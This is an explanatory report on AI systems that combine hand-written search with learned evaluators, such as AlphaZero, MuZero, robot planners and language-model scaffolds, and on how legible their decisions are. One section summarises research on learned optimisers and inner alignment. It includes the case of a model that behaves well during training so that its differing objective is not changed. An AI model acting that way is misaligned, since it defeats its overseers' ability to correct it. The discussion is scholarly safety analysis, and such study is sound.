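# Designed search with learned evaluators: is the optimisation understandable?

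## What is designed and what is learned in these systems?

In AI systems that use designed search with learned evaluators, people write the procedure for choosing among options, and neural networks guide it by estimating which options are worth examining, how good each one is and sometimes what would happen next. The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Some robots plan their movements this way, and some software uses the same approach to fix bugs by calling a language model repeatedly. People who work on AI safety are interested in these systems because programmers can read the search code, but nobody can interpret the networks' trained numbers well.

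*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) includes a diagram of one AlphaZero decision. AlphaZero was playing White against Stockfish, a champion conventional chess engine, which had just moved its queen (29...Qf8 in chess notation). The diagram shows the search after 100 simulated continuations, then after 1,000, and so on up to a million, each time with the ten positions it had visited most. Each position has a number from 0 to 100, the estimated result for White. The search explored one pawn move, 30.c6, but AlphaZero played another, 30.d5.

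The diagram is a good record of a decision. A reader can see how the search distributed its visits and how the estimates changed as the search grew. But a neural network produced those estimates, and the diagram doesn't show how it computed them.

### Policy, value and reward

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers (here, an encoding of the board), multiplies and adds them layer by layer using stored numbers called parameters or weights, and outputs other numbers. Training sets the weights, so nobody picks them by hand. The tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes training as an optimisation in its own right, which tunes the parameters to minimise a cost function, the measure of error.

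AlphaZero's network takes a position $s$ and returns $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. The policy $p$ gives a probability for each move. It is also called the policy prior, because the search uses it before exploring a move. The value $v$ is a single number that estimates how the game will end. The reward is the actual score from the game, not an estimate. In chess it comes once, at the end, and is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. In a video game, points arrive during play, and the value then means the total reward still to come, usually with distant rewards counting for less. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the policy as the move to play, the value as the predicted winner and the reward as the points a move scores.

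AlphaZero begins with random weights and plays against itself. Each finished game yields a result $z$ and, for every position in it, the proportions $\pi$ in which the search favoured the available moves. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The squared difference pulls the value towards the real result. The logarithmic term pulls the policy towards the moves that the search favoured, and the last term keeps the weights small. None of these terms refers to king safety, pawn structure or any other idea a chess teacher would recognise. If the weights encode something like those ideas, the network learned it in training.

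### The five parts

The decision after 29...Qf8 has five parts: an objective, a world model, a source of candidate options, an evaluator and a search rule. The objective is what counts as success, here winning. The world model predicts what follows from an action, and for AlphaZero it is just the rules of chess. The candidates come from both the rules, which determine the legal moves, and the policy prior, which guides which of them the search tries early. The evaluator, here the value network, scores positions in which the game is still going on. The search rule determines where to look next and which move to play. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures one branch at a time, favouring branches that look good or have had few visits. It bases the final choice on the visit count, the number of times the search has passed through each move.

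The objective and the evaluator are easy to conflate, which causes much confusion. DeepMind's researchers wrote AlphaZero's objective in one line. But at move 30, most simulated continuations stop well before the game ends, so the objective as written is hardly used in the decision. The search relies instead on $v$, a learned estimate of the objective. Knowing exactly what objective the designers specified therefore tells us much less than one might hope about what the search is optimising at any given moment.

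People built all five parts of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit its success to, among other things, a single-chip chess search engine, heavy use of search extensions (looking deeper along selected lines) and a complex evaluation function. In engines of this type, as Silver and colleagues describe them, strong players and programmers construct the features of a position that add or subtract points, and tune how much each one counts. Somebody had a reason for including every term in Deep Blue's evaluator, but a long list of interacting terms can still surprise the people who wrote it.

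MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, plans without being given the rules. One learned function turns the observations so far into an internal state, another takes that state and a hypothetical action and predicts the next state and the reward, and a third computes a policy and a value from the state. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require the internal states to match anything on the board. People still wrote the tree search that runs over these states, and it is much the same as AlphaZero's.

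Robots often use a different kind of search, under the heading of model-predictive control: plan several steps ahead, carry out only the beginning of the plan, look again, replan. In *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026), a person gives the robot a picture of where it should end up. The planner draws candidate action sequences from a hand-written description of how a simple vehicle can roll and turn. A learned world model predicts where each sequence would lead, and a formula compares the prediction with the goal picture. The planner keeps the best sequences, fits a bell curve to them, samples again from the curve, and after a fixed number of rounds the robot executes the first action of the best sequence. This is the cross-entropy method. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) gives a typical cost for an action sequence $a$ over $H$ steps:

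$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z_H(a) - z^* \rVert^2 ,$$

where $z_H(a)$ is the predicted end state and $z^*$ the goal. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) likewise measures distance to a goal, for a robot that works by touch as well as sight.

That formula seems to fit only under "mixed", because it is partly designed and partly learned. An engineer wrote it, and it is a one-line squared distance, but it measures the distance between outputs of a trained network. Two scenes count as close if the network gives them similar features, and the formula doesn't determine whether those features represent the closed door between the robot and the goal.

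The newest kind of system puts a language model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and controls how its outputs are used. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes versions in which a textbook search algorithm determines which model call runs on which state, while the calls propose the next steps and rate them. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of a current example, the coding agent Moatless Tools. It runs full MCTS with visit counts and gives each node of the tree a reward between −100 and +100.

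| Part | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | MuZero | Model-predictive-control robot | Language model in a tree-search scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Designed: win | Designed: −1, 0 or +1 at the end | Designed: game result or points | Designed: reach the scene in the goal image | Designed as a written task; the model interprets the words |
| World model | Designed: rules of chess | Designed: rules of the game | Learned | Learned | Learned if the model predicts the next state; otherwise the scaffold carries out the action |
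| Source of candidates | Designed: move generator | Mixed: rules list the moves, learned policy ranks them | Mixed: fixed set of actions, learned policy ranks them | Designed: sampling, refitted each round | Learned: the model writes the options |
| Evaluator | Designed: hand-built features | Learned: value network | Learned: value and reward predictions | Mixed: designed distance over learned features | Usually learned: the model rates the options |
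| Search rule | Designed: alpha-beta search | Designed: MCTS | Designed: MCTS | Designed: cross-entropy method | Designed: MCTS, breadth-first or similar |

In the scaffolds, at least, much of the division into five parts exists in the code itself. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) comes with a software package that declares the world model, the policy and the evaluator as separate roles, each played by a language model, and the same role objects work with either breadth-first search or MCTS. Moatless Tools also keeps its inner agent separate from the control flow, so either a plain loop or a tree search can call the agent with no change to the agent's code. The robot planner has a similar division between search and model. According to *Bilinear World Models*, the cross-entropy method treats the learned world model as a black box, sending in actions and reading off predictions.

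### Search that nobody wrote

People wrote every entry in the bottom row of the table, but a neural network might also learn a search procedure of its own during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the standard treatment of this possibility. Under its definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A trained model that meets this definition is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, and the training process that produced it is the base optimiser.

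By this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal process, not on how purposeful its behaviour looks. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search. Its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers likewise run no search of their own, although training optimised them.

Why should training ever produce a search? The paper has a small model of this. Suppose the environment comes in $N$ varieties, each needing its own way of acting, and training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, one bit being enough to halve the set of remaining possibilities. A network able to do $x$ bits of searching when it runs costs $f(x)$ bits of training to produce. Whatever training has left over goes into ready-made habits, thinly spread across all $N$ varieties, while the network can point its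 own search at whichever variety turns up. The optimisation that reaches each variety is then

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$. It pays to invest in internal search until one more bit of it costs $N$ bits of training, and so the more varied the world, the stronger the pull. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, which it is. (It says nothing, for instance, about whether gradual training can find its way to a working search procedure, a difficulty they discuss separately.)

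*Risks from Learned Optimization* raises two concerns. A system might carry out powerful optimisation that its programmers never intended. Its internal objective might also be wrong, because training selects on behaviour and doesn't specify that objective directly. In the paper's example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors happen to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there, so in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent may steer capably to the red objects instead of the doors. The paper calls the problem of getting the internal objective to match the training objective "inner alignment". In the worst case, a model with a different objective behaves well during training so that training won't change its objective.

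People wrote AlphaZero's tree search, so it is not a learned optimiser. AlphaZero as a whole does count as an optimiser under the 2019 definition, and Hubinger and colleagues cite it as one that engineers built deliberately, with "hard-coded" tree search and learned heuristics. They also suggest that building the search in by hand might reduce the pressure on training to produce another one. The value network could still, in principle, run a small search of its own each time the tree search calls it, and a log of the tree would not show this.

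In 2021, Evan Hubinger said on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that he had no idea how often trained networks do this, and guessed that most systems of the day had no such structure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since reported evidence suggestive of a search-based planning mechanism inside a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle, with no designed search around it. It is also unclear what counts as "search". In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) note that an image classifier also narrows an enormous set of possibilities down to one answer, layer by layer, but that hardly anybody means this when they worry about hidden optimisation. They admit that they do not know exactly where the line between the two lies.

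### Three tests of legibility

In this report, a system is legible if an outsider with the code and logs, but no access to the designers, can reconstruct how a choice was made, explain why the options got their scores, and predict what a change to the system would do. An outsider may be able to do one of these without the others, so each is tested separately.

In a made-up example, a game program has run 800 simulations and logged 700 visits to move A, with an average value of 62 out of 100, and 100 visits to move B, with an average of 48. The program is designed to play the most visited move. An outsider can check the counts, apply the rule and arrive at A, so the program passes on reconstruction. To find out why A scores 62, the outsider can follow the log down the tree to the positions that the search evaluated, but each has only a number from the value network. The program fails on explanation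 because printing out the network's weights would show every multiplication behind that number without giving a reason that a chess player, or anyone else, could agree or disagree with. If a Deep Blue-style evaluator replaced the network, the outsider could get at least one step further, because each position's score would break down into separate amounts for material, the king's shelter and other features.

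Whether the outsider can predict the effect of a change depends on which part changes. NicholasKees and janus observe that in a hand-written search the target has a definite place. In MCTS it is the evaluation function, and anyone can see how replacing it would redirect the search. For a learned search, they say, nobody yet knows what form the target takes or how it connects to the rest. This gives designed search a real but limited advantage. The outsider can work out what the tree search will do with a new table of scores. If the engineers retrain the value network with draws worth slightly less than before, the outsider can guess that the program will avoid draws more often, but would have to run it to find out in which positions, and how much the rest of its play would suffer.

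Readable code can also mislead about the scores. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Hubinger about a hypothetical maze program with a variable called "my_utility", set to the length of the path, and another called "my_maximizer", to which a bad programmer has assigned a function that minimises. The names suggest that the program looks for long paths, but it finds the shortest. Hubinger replied that a tool that revealed the names but not the implementation could badly mislead an investigator about the program's objective. The names in the table's systems call for the same caution. "Value" in a game program and "reward" in a scaffold are labels that programmers gave to a slot in the code, and where a network fills that slot, only testing can show how well the number matches its label.

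## Why expect a designed search to be easier to trust?

People often trust a machine they didn't build because somebody can explain how its parts work. When the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft, it considers both test results and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem. Alex Flint uses this example in *Search versus design* (2020), an essay arguing that people have better grounds for trusting systems they designed than systems produced by training. By this argument, AlphaZero's tree search deserves more trust than its value network.

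Flint uses "search" to mean finding a system by optimisation. Engineers write down an objective, a computer tries enormous numbers of candidate systems, and the engineers keep the one that scores best. Training a neural network is the main example. The tree search that AlphaZero runs while playing falls under what Flint calls "design", because people wrote it. For AI systems, Flint's "search" roughly means "training".

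### Sorting integers

Suppose someone who doesn't know the standard sorting algorithms needs a program to sort lists of whole numbers, and a single wrong output would kill many people. Flint compares training a neural network with writing the program from scratch in Python. The network looks promising at first. Everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, so the training signal would be perfectly consistent. A computer can generate unlimited examples, and the possible kinds of input are known. Suppose the network then passes every test.

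Flint still wouldn't deploy it. The tests only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, and nobody knows what the network will do beyond them. To gain confidence, Flint would trace how each number moved through the layers, write pseudocode for the pieces that made sense, and build an account of the whole network. Nobody could check whether that account described a correct sorting algorithm until it was finished.

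The Python programmer starts with most of this. A simple hand-written sorting program might rely on one small function that inserts a new number into its proper place in an ordered list. The full program begins with an empty list and calls the function once for each number in the input. An empty list is in order, and each call adds one number while keeping the list in order, so the result is right however long the input is. That reasoning uses only the one-sentence description of the function, which anyone can check separately by reading the function's code.

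The sorting example favours design, as Flint more or less admits. Programmers already know how to sort, whereas machine learning is attractive because it solves problems for which nobody has a direct solution, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs. But the example still shows that a designed program can be easier to trust because a true description of a part covers every case, including those nobody tested.

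### Parts that come with stories

In Flint's account, designers alternate between putting materials together to see what happens (construction) and reorganising the result into parts that a person can describe briefly (factorisation). For example, a programmer who has written a long, complicated routine for finding the lowest point of a curve wraps it in a function, documents the inputs and outputs, and can then forget the details.

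Building a system and organising it each go wrong without the other. A program that only grows ends up like a house where electricians keep adding cables and never remove the old ones. Software companies make the opposite mistake when they divide a system into modules before anyone has built anything. Designers learn about their materials by building, so modules drawn up too early are based on guesses.

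Flint defines a "helpful story" as a description of an object that is both simple and accurate. Simple means easy for a person to understand, which is not the same as short (most people follow a complicated family quarrel more easily than a page of abstract algebra). Accurate means that nobody is harmed or surprised by treating the object as if it were as simple as the story. Flint calls an object together with a helpful story an "abstraction layer". A "comprehensible artifact" is an abstraction layer whose parts are also comprehensible artifacts, joined by a limited amount of extra material. This limit lets an investigator check a large system level by level, without having to understand more than a fixed amount of the extra material at once.

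A car meets the last definition, but a living tree doesn't, even after centuries of botany. Flint's most useful example is a network that tells cats from dogs. It has a good story, which is that a picture goes in and a label with a probability comes out. Programmers can build on that story, so the network is an abstraction layer. But it isn't a comprehensible artifact, because nobody can divide it cleanly into parts that have their own stories.

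The same is true of AlphaZero's value network. Its story is that it takes a board position and returns an estimate of the result, and the tree search relies on this story just as the sorting program relies on its small function. An investigator can check the code level by level, from the rule that picks the move down to the line that calls the network, but no further. By Flint's definition, AlphaZero as a whole is not a comprehensible artifact, even though its search code is.

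How much harder an opaque part makes a system to understand depends on what that part does. Suppose explicit algorithms did all the planning and causal reasoning, and neural networks only turned camera images into lists of objects. The networks could still make mistakes, but an investigator could read every later step. AlphaZero is nearly the reverse, because its neural network judges which positions are good while the readable part keeps track of the search.

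### Why training leaves the stories out

Flint describes training as construction with no factorisation. Each adjustment of the weights is made only to improve the score, and being easy to describe does not raise a network's score. Flint also argues that the great majority of possible valid Python programs are tangled, so a person would have to look through very many to find one that a software company would accept. Networks are presumably similar, so even one that began well organised would probably become less so with each adjustment.

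The argument is plausible, but training doesn't pick networks at random, so counting the possible networks can't settle which kind it finds. Flint's survey also includes some evidence against the argument. Chris Olah and colleagues studied networks that classify images, and reported circle detectors assembled from curve detectors, and dog-head detectors assembled from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. That looks a lot like factorisation, though Flint stresses that it is little to show for years of work on networks with no memory and a simple task. Training probably does sometimes produce parts with stories, but it doesn't supply the stories, and finding them is slow.

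Explaining a system's answers afterwards is risky because the explanation may not match how the system reached them. Mike Wu and colleagues trained networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions, would give nearly the same answers. On one yes-or-no task, the flowchart agreed with the network on about 85 to 90 per cent of test cases. On the rest it gave the opposite answer, and those are the cases where a doctor would most want an explanation. Even where the two agreed, the flowchart didn't describe how the network reached its answer. A second system trained to write chess commentary on AlphaZero's evaluations would probably have the same problem.

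The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would rather avoid opaque models altogether. She argues that finite data can't identify one best model, so many models will do almost equally well, and some of those are likely to be simple enough to read. Flint agrees with much of this but thinks it is too strict to require that a model be simple enough to read. People can trust both a hammer, which they understand on sight, and a 3D printer, which they understand only with the manual.

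Flint proposes automating design, so that computers produce a system and its manual together. Human designers work at a fixed pace, whereas training speeds up with every new data centre. Flint acknowledges that nobody knows how to automate design, or even quite what design is. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, has since described a related aim called "intentional design", which means using knowledge of a network's internals to steer its training. That is still a long way from producing a network with an accurate manual.

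### Is AlphaZero designed?

In June 2020 Flint had made a shorter version of the argument in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that a model may learn things that nobody can check. For example, a model that predicts what Alice will say probably represents something about what she is thinking, but only her words are available as training data.

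Flint imagines a world with machine learning but no Newton. Engineers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary observations, and it predicts the planets' positions very well. Presumably it has captured something like the law of gravity, but nobody can read the law off the weights. The engineers could train the network to output an explanation too, but since they don't know the right one, they can only reward explanations that sound brief and plausible, and a false explanation can sound that way. One commenter doubted that the network would contain Newton's laws, since people predicted the heavens for centuries without them. That would make the problem worse, if anything, because an investigator wouldn't know what to look for. Rohin Shah, summarising Flint's reply in the Alignment Newsletter, took it as a fairly general argument against optimising a system by its inputs and outputs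 alone.

Flint answered that people build aeroplanes, microwaves and railways by design. Christiano replied in the comments that in AI, training was far outperforming design, and that "design" was basically another word for finding some way to do it. But he thought AI systems might one day do the designing, which could close the gap.

A commenter called Vaniver then used AlphaZero to argue that the advantage of training depends on where in the system it is used. Go programs that learn easily beat those that don't, but MuZero, which learns more than AlphaZero, is only somewhat stronger. If using design at that level sacrifices so little strength, it might be worthwhile. Flint found it helpful to see AlphaZero this way, as a mixture of design and search.

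The two programs run much the same tree search and differ mainly in whether the world model is learned. The small gap between them is therefore some evidence of how much performance a program gives up by using a hand-written world model in games whose rules are known exactly. It doesn't measure the loss from a hand-written search, and it is little evidence about household robots, which work in kitchens and other places where no exact rules are available.

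Another commenter objected to the label "hybrid". OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, was trained with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that people designed. The commenter argued that if one designed algorithm makes AlphaZero a hybrid, then OpenAI Five and many current proposals for building advanced AI are hybrids too, and the label is no longer useful. The commenter wondered whether the difference was that AlphaZero runs its tree search while it plays, and also couldn't see how AlphaZero made progress on Christiano's problem. Vaniver accepted the first point, saying that perhaps only biological evolution is search at every level. Vaniver suggested that a design matters because it comes with an explanation of why it will work, whereas a search only returns what it found.

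An algorithm that runs during a decision makes that decision easier to reconstruct than one that runs only during training. Proximal policy optimisation explains how OpenAI Five's weights changed during training, but not why the system retreated at a particular moment in a match. AlphaZero's tree search runs while the system is choosing a move, so the record of the search shows how that move came out ahead of the others.

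The objection about headway mostly holds. The value network was produced by the kind of training Christiano worried about. The problem is slightly less severe in games, because anyone can check who won. But a database of results doesn't record why White stood better at move 30, so nobody can train the network to report those reasons truthfully.

A third commenter asked whether design could ever be enough for a system that learns. Suppose engineers build an artificial general intelligence (a system with broad human-like abilities), understand every part of it on the first day, and then tell it to read a book. Some of what makes it work will then have come from learning, and nobody will have designed that part. Flint answered that people should design the basic architecture, and the finished system can then search for explanations and plans of its own.

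The commenter spent most of their time on an architecture with a legible, hand-written learning algorithm, and reported that all the problems of alignment (getting a system to pursue what people want) were "still really really hard". An opaque learning algorithm would be even worse. This is one researcher's experience, not an experiment, but the reason for the difficulty also applies to AlphaZero. Its learning rule fits on one line, but its trained weights hold nearly everything it has learned about chess.

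### What a label guarantees

Flint's argument depends on the stories being true. John Wentworth attacks a similar kind of confidence in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). The example is a small diagram of causes in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of those can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. With $S$ for season, $K$ for sprinkler, $R$ for rain, $W$ for wet and $L$ for slippery, the diagram corresponds to

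$$P(S,K,R,W,L) = P(S)\,P(K \mid S)\,P(R \mid S)\,P(W \mid K,R)\,P(L \mid W).$$

The mathematics doesn't depend on the names that make the program look easy to interpret. Wentworth reuses the same structure for an unrelated example, in which the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, those affect sleep, and sleep affects the next day's productivity. If somebody replaces the names with random strings, the program runs exactly as before, but a human reader can no longer tell what it represents.

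For Wentworth, interpreting a system means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world, which a labelled diagram doesn't do. A researcher who finds a node labelled "tree" still has to check that it responds to trees, just as they would with a neuron that activates on pictures of trees. Wentworth suggests we may even be lucky that neural networks are becoming the dominant approach, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled node means.

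Flint ran into the problem while writing the essay. As a small experiment, Flint took notes while spending about five hours over three days on a script for managing projects on Google's cloud service. One request kept returning the error code 403, "Forbidden", which by convention points to a problem with permissions, so Flint spent some time changing how the script logged in. Flint then tried project names that existed and names that didn't, and found that the service returned the same code for any project that didn't exist yet. People had designed every part of the system, but the error code still misled an experienced programmer.

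Several people replied to Wentworth's post that its title goes too far. One compared a probabilistic model that has $M$ unlabelled parameters with a neural network that needs $N$ for the same problem. The smaller model is easier to interpret if $M$ is 5 and $N$ is 5,000, but both are hopeless if $M$ is a trillion and $N$ is a quadrillion. The difference is one of degree, and it may stop mattering for very large systems. In a small-scale project covered by the Alignment Newsletter, Stanislav Böhm and colleagues removed most of the weights from a network that reads handwritten digits, until a person could look at the whole calculation. Shah noticed, for instance, that blank rows of pixels at the top of an image seemed to count towards classifying it as a 7. He also thought that the method wouldn't scale to larger networks.

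Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Another commenter pointed to the Unity game engine and to RenderMan, Pixar's program for turning 3D scenes into pictures. Both are too complex for any one person to understand, yet far easier to interpret than a learned model, because people wrote them piece by piece. According to a related reply, the trouble comes from the "learning" in "deep learning", not the "deep" part that Wentworth had blamed. A neural network would be perfectly interpretable if somebody chose a meaning for each neuron and set the weights to match. This fits the difference between Deep Blue and AlphaZero. If Deep Blue's evaluator has a term called "king safety", an investigator can read the code that calculates it and see whether the name is accurate.

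The reply most relevant to tree search was that it would be a big step forward if researchers took a neural network apart and found it running a known procedure for reasoning over a huge web of probabilities, even if the web itself remained a mystery. Engineers who use the procedure directly have that understanding from the start. Another commenter partly agreed, but noted that the web on its own is a circuit much like a neural network, so the advantage lies in the procedure that runs over it.

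The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero. Its designers wrote the tree search, so researchers don't have to look for it as they did for planning inside the box-pushing network. The structure also limits what each part can do. During a game, the value network affects the choice of move only through the number it returns for each position. Even when that number is bad, the network can't change the rule that uses it. An investigator therefore knows where a mistaken judgement enters the decision, even if they don't know why the network made it.

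What, then, does the word "value" guarantee? Suppose a prankster renamed the network's value output "gloominess" everywhere in the code. AlphaZero would play exactly the same moves. The number is connected to winning in two other ways. The search favours moves that lead to high numbers for the player making them, and training pulled the numbers towards the results of real games. The training connection gives a more exact meaning than the word does. For a single position, let $z$ be the result of a game that passes through it. The value $v$ with the smallest average squared error satisfies

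$$\frac{d}{dv}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-v)^2\big] = 2v - 2\,\mathbb{E}[z] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \mathbb{E}[z].$$

If the player to move goes on to win 40 games out of 100, draw 50 and lose 10, the best $v$ is 0.3. So an ideally trained value would be the average result when AlphaZero plays itself from that position, not the result with perfect play or against Stockfish. The formula also doesn't determine what the network should output for positions that never came up in training, though the network still produces a number for them and that number is also called a value.

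The label is at least easy to test for positions that do come up. An investigator can collect positions that the network scores at about 0.3, have AlphaZero play them out against itself many times, and check whether the results average 0.3. If they do, the label is accurate for positions of that kind, though the investigator won't know which features of the positions produced the score.

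## How does tree search with a learned evaluator choose, and what does its record explain?

AlphaZero picks a move by running a routine called a simulation many times and counting how many simulations went through each move. Each simulation follows a line of play for some way, runs the network once and stops, whereas a simulation in older Monte Carlo programs usually played random moves until the game ended. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each simulation into four phases: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

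### From a position to a move

The program stores the search as a tree of positions joined by moves. For each legal move $a$ in a position $s$, it stores the network's prior $P(s,a)$, the visit count $N(s,a)$ and a mean value $Q(s,a)$. The mean value is the average evaluation from the simulations that passed through the move, from the perspective of the player to move in $s$.

Selection begins at the current position. The program calculates a score for every legal move and follows the move with the highest:

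$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

Here $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to all the moves from $s$, and $c$ is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second term, the exploration bonus, is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks each time the search visits that move. It slowly rises while the search visits other moves, because $\sqrt{N(s)}$ keeps growing. The program repeats the calculation at the next position, choosing for the opponent by the same rule, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.

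In MuZero, $c$ is not quite constant. Schrittwieser and colleagues set it to

$$c = 1.25 + \log\frac{N(s)+19{,}653}{19{,}652},$$

which creeps up from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations, so treating it as fixed does little harm in a search of that size. Video games need a further adjustment, because their scores have no fixed limit. There MuZero rescales every $Q$ using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. Anyone replaying such a search needs those two values at every step, because the same $Q$ can count for more early in the search than it does later.

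Expansion and evaluation happen together when the program adds the new position to the tree and runs the network on it. The network's move probabilities become the priors for the moves from that position, and its value output $v$ becomes the evaluation. If the game is over, the program uses the real result instead. Each new move starts with zero visits and a $Q$ of 0.

Backup carries $v$ along the path to the current position and updates each move on the way:

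$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N\,Q + v}{N+1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N+1 .$$

The sign of $v$ flips at alternate moves, because a good position for White is a bad one for Black. If a move has three visits with an average of 0.3 and the next simulation returns −0.1, its new average is (3 × 0.3 − 0.1)/4 = 0.2.

The averaging is a design decision. Engines such as Stockfish use minimax, which assumes that each side will pick its best reply and passes that single score upwards. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that averaging lets the network's errors cancel out over a large part of the tree, whereas minimax carries the biggest error to the top. But averaging also makes a score harder to explain. Under minimax, a move's score comes from one position at the end of one line of play, which an investigator can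 examine. Under averaging, thousands of positions may each have contributed a little, including some that the program reached only by trying a bad reply.

When the simulations run out, the program chooses a move using only the visit counts for the current position. In matches, AlphaZero plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest $Q$. A move with two visits can have a high average by luck, but the search keeps returning to a move only if its average stays high.

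During training, AlphaZero picks each move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count, which makes the games more varied. MuZero does the same in Atari games but first raises each count to the power $1/T$, and lowers $T$ as training goes on. With 700 visits to one action and 100 to another, the first has an 87.5 per cent chance of being chosen at $T=1$, 98 per cent at $T=0.5$ and 99.96 per cent at $T=0.25$. So an outsider reconstructing a training game would need $T$ and the random draw as well as the visit counts.

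### How the search trains the network

The visit counts have a second use, because they supply the target for the policy in AlphaZero's training loss. If the search gave nine-tenths of its visits to one of two moves, and the network gives that move probability $p$, the policy term of the loss is

$$-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $p = 0.9$. The network does best by reproducing the search's own proportions.

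An ideally trained prior therefore has an exact meaning, just as the value does. A prior of 0.9 for a move means that, in positions like this one, the search tends to give that move about nine-tenths of its visits. The prior predicts the search's behaviour, so it indicates the move's quality only if the search was good.

The search and the network improve each other. When the network's priors predict the search's choices well, the next search can skip most of the poor moves and look further ahead, so its visit counts make better training data. The game results correct the network's value estimates. Silver and colleagues updated a single network continually, whereas the earlier AlphaGo Zero used a new version for self-play only after it had won 55 per cent of its games against the old one. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games, in which an 800-simulation search of about 40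 milliseconds chose each move.

The loop can also preserve a mistake. If the prior for a move is so low that the search never visits it, the training target for that move is zero, and the next network will probably give it an even lower prior. To counter this, the program mixes random noise into the priors at the current position during training games, so the search occasionally visits moves with tiny priors. If a visit returns a high value, the search goes back to the move, and the next round of training raises its prior.

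This affects the second test of legibility, explanation. The record of a match game contains the prior for each move but not the training searches that produced it. Even if all those searches had been saved, nobody could trace a particular prior to particular games, because training used them all to adjust the same weights.

### A move the search never examined

Suppose the program has tried one move from a position but not a second, and the first move's mean value has settled at 0.3. Values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The $Q$ of an untried move is 0, $c$ is 1, and the priors contain no noise. All $N$ simulations so far went to the first move.

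The untried move has no visits, so its score is $0 + P\sqrt{N}/(1+0) = P\sqrt{N}$, where $P$ is its prior. The first move scores at least 0.3. The program therefore can't select the untried move until

$$P\sqrt{N} > 0.3, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N > \left(\frac{0.3}{P}\right)^{2}.$$

The program examines a move with a prior of 0.1 only after more than 9 simulations, and a move with a prior of 0.01 only after more than 900. Making the prior ten times smaller makes the required number of simulations a hundred times larger. In a search of 800 simulations, the second move's score reaches only 0.01 × 28.3 = 0.283, so the program never examines it.

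These thresholds are minimums, because the first move has an exploration bonus of its own. If the position has only these two moves, and their priors add up to 1, the full condition is

$$P\sqrt{N} > 0.3 + (1-P)\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N} .$$

The wait is then 24 simulations for a prior of 0.1 and 1,089 for a prior of 0.01.

After 800 simulations, the log for the position looks like this:

| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Mean value $Q$ |
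|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 800 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last column is a placeholder and doesn't mean that the program expected an even game after the second move. The program gave the move a prior but made no further judgement of it. The log would be identical whether the move won by force or lost the queen. An outsider can explain exactly why the search ignored the move (the prior was too low for a search of this length), but can't tell from the log whether ignoring it was a mistake.

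The conventions make a surprising difference to how soon a move is tried. In their description of MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues assume that board-game values run from 0 to 1. Untried moves start with a $Q$ of 0, which on this scale means a loss. The first move's 0.3 becomes 0.65, and with $c$ still at 1 the second move needs more than 42 simulations before it is tried if its prior is 0.1, and more than 4,225 if it is 0.01. MuZero's slightly larger $c$ is still too small for a move with a prior of 0.01 to be tried in a search of 800 simulations, since 1.29 × 0.01 × 28.3 is only about 0.36. An outsider can still work out the effect of this change from the code without understanding the network.

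### What the visits add up to

A formula for choosing the next simulation doesn't make it obvious what hundreds of simulations will produce together. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) supplies an answer. The proportions of visits approximate the solution to an optimisation problem, in which the program tries to put its visits on moves with a high $Q$ but pays a penalty for departing from the network's priors. The penalty's weight is

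$$\lambda = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N},$$

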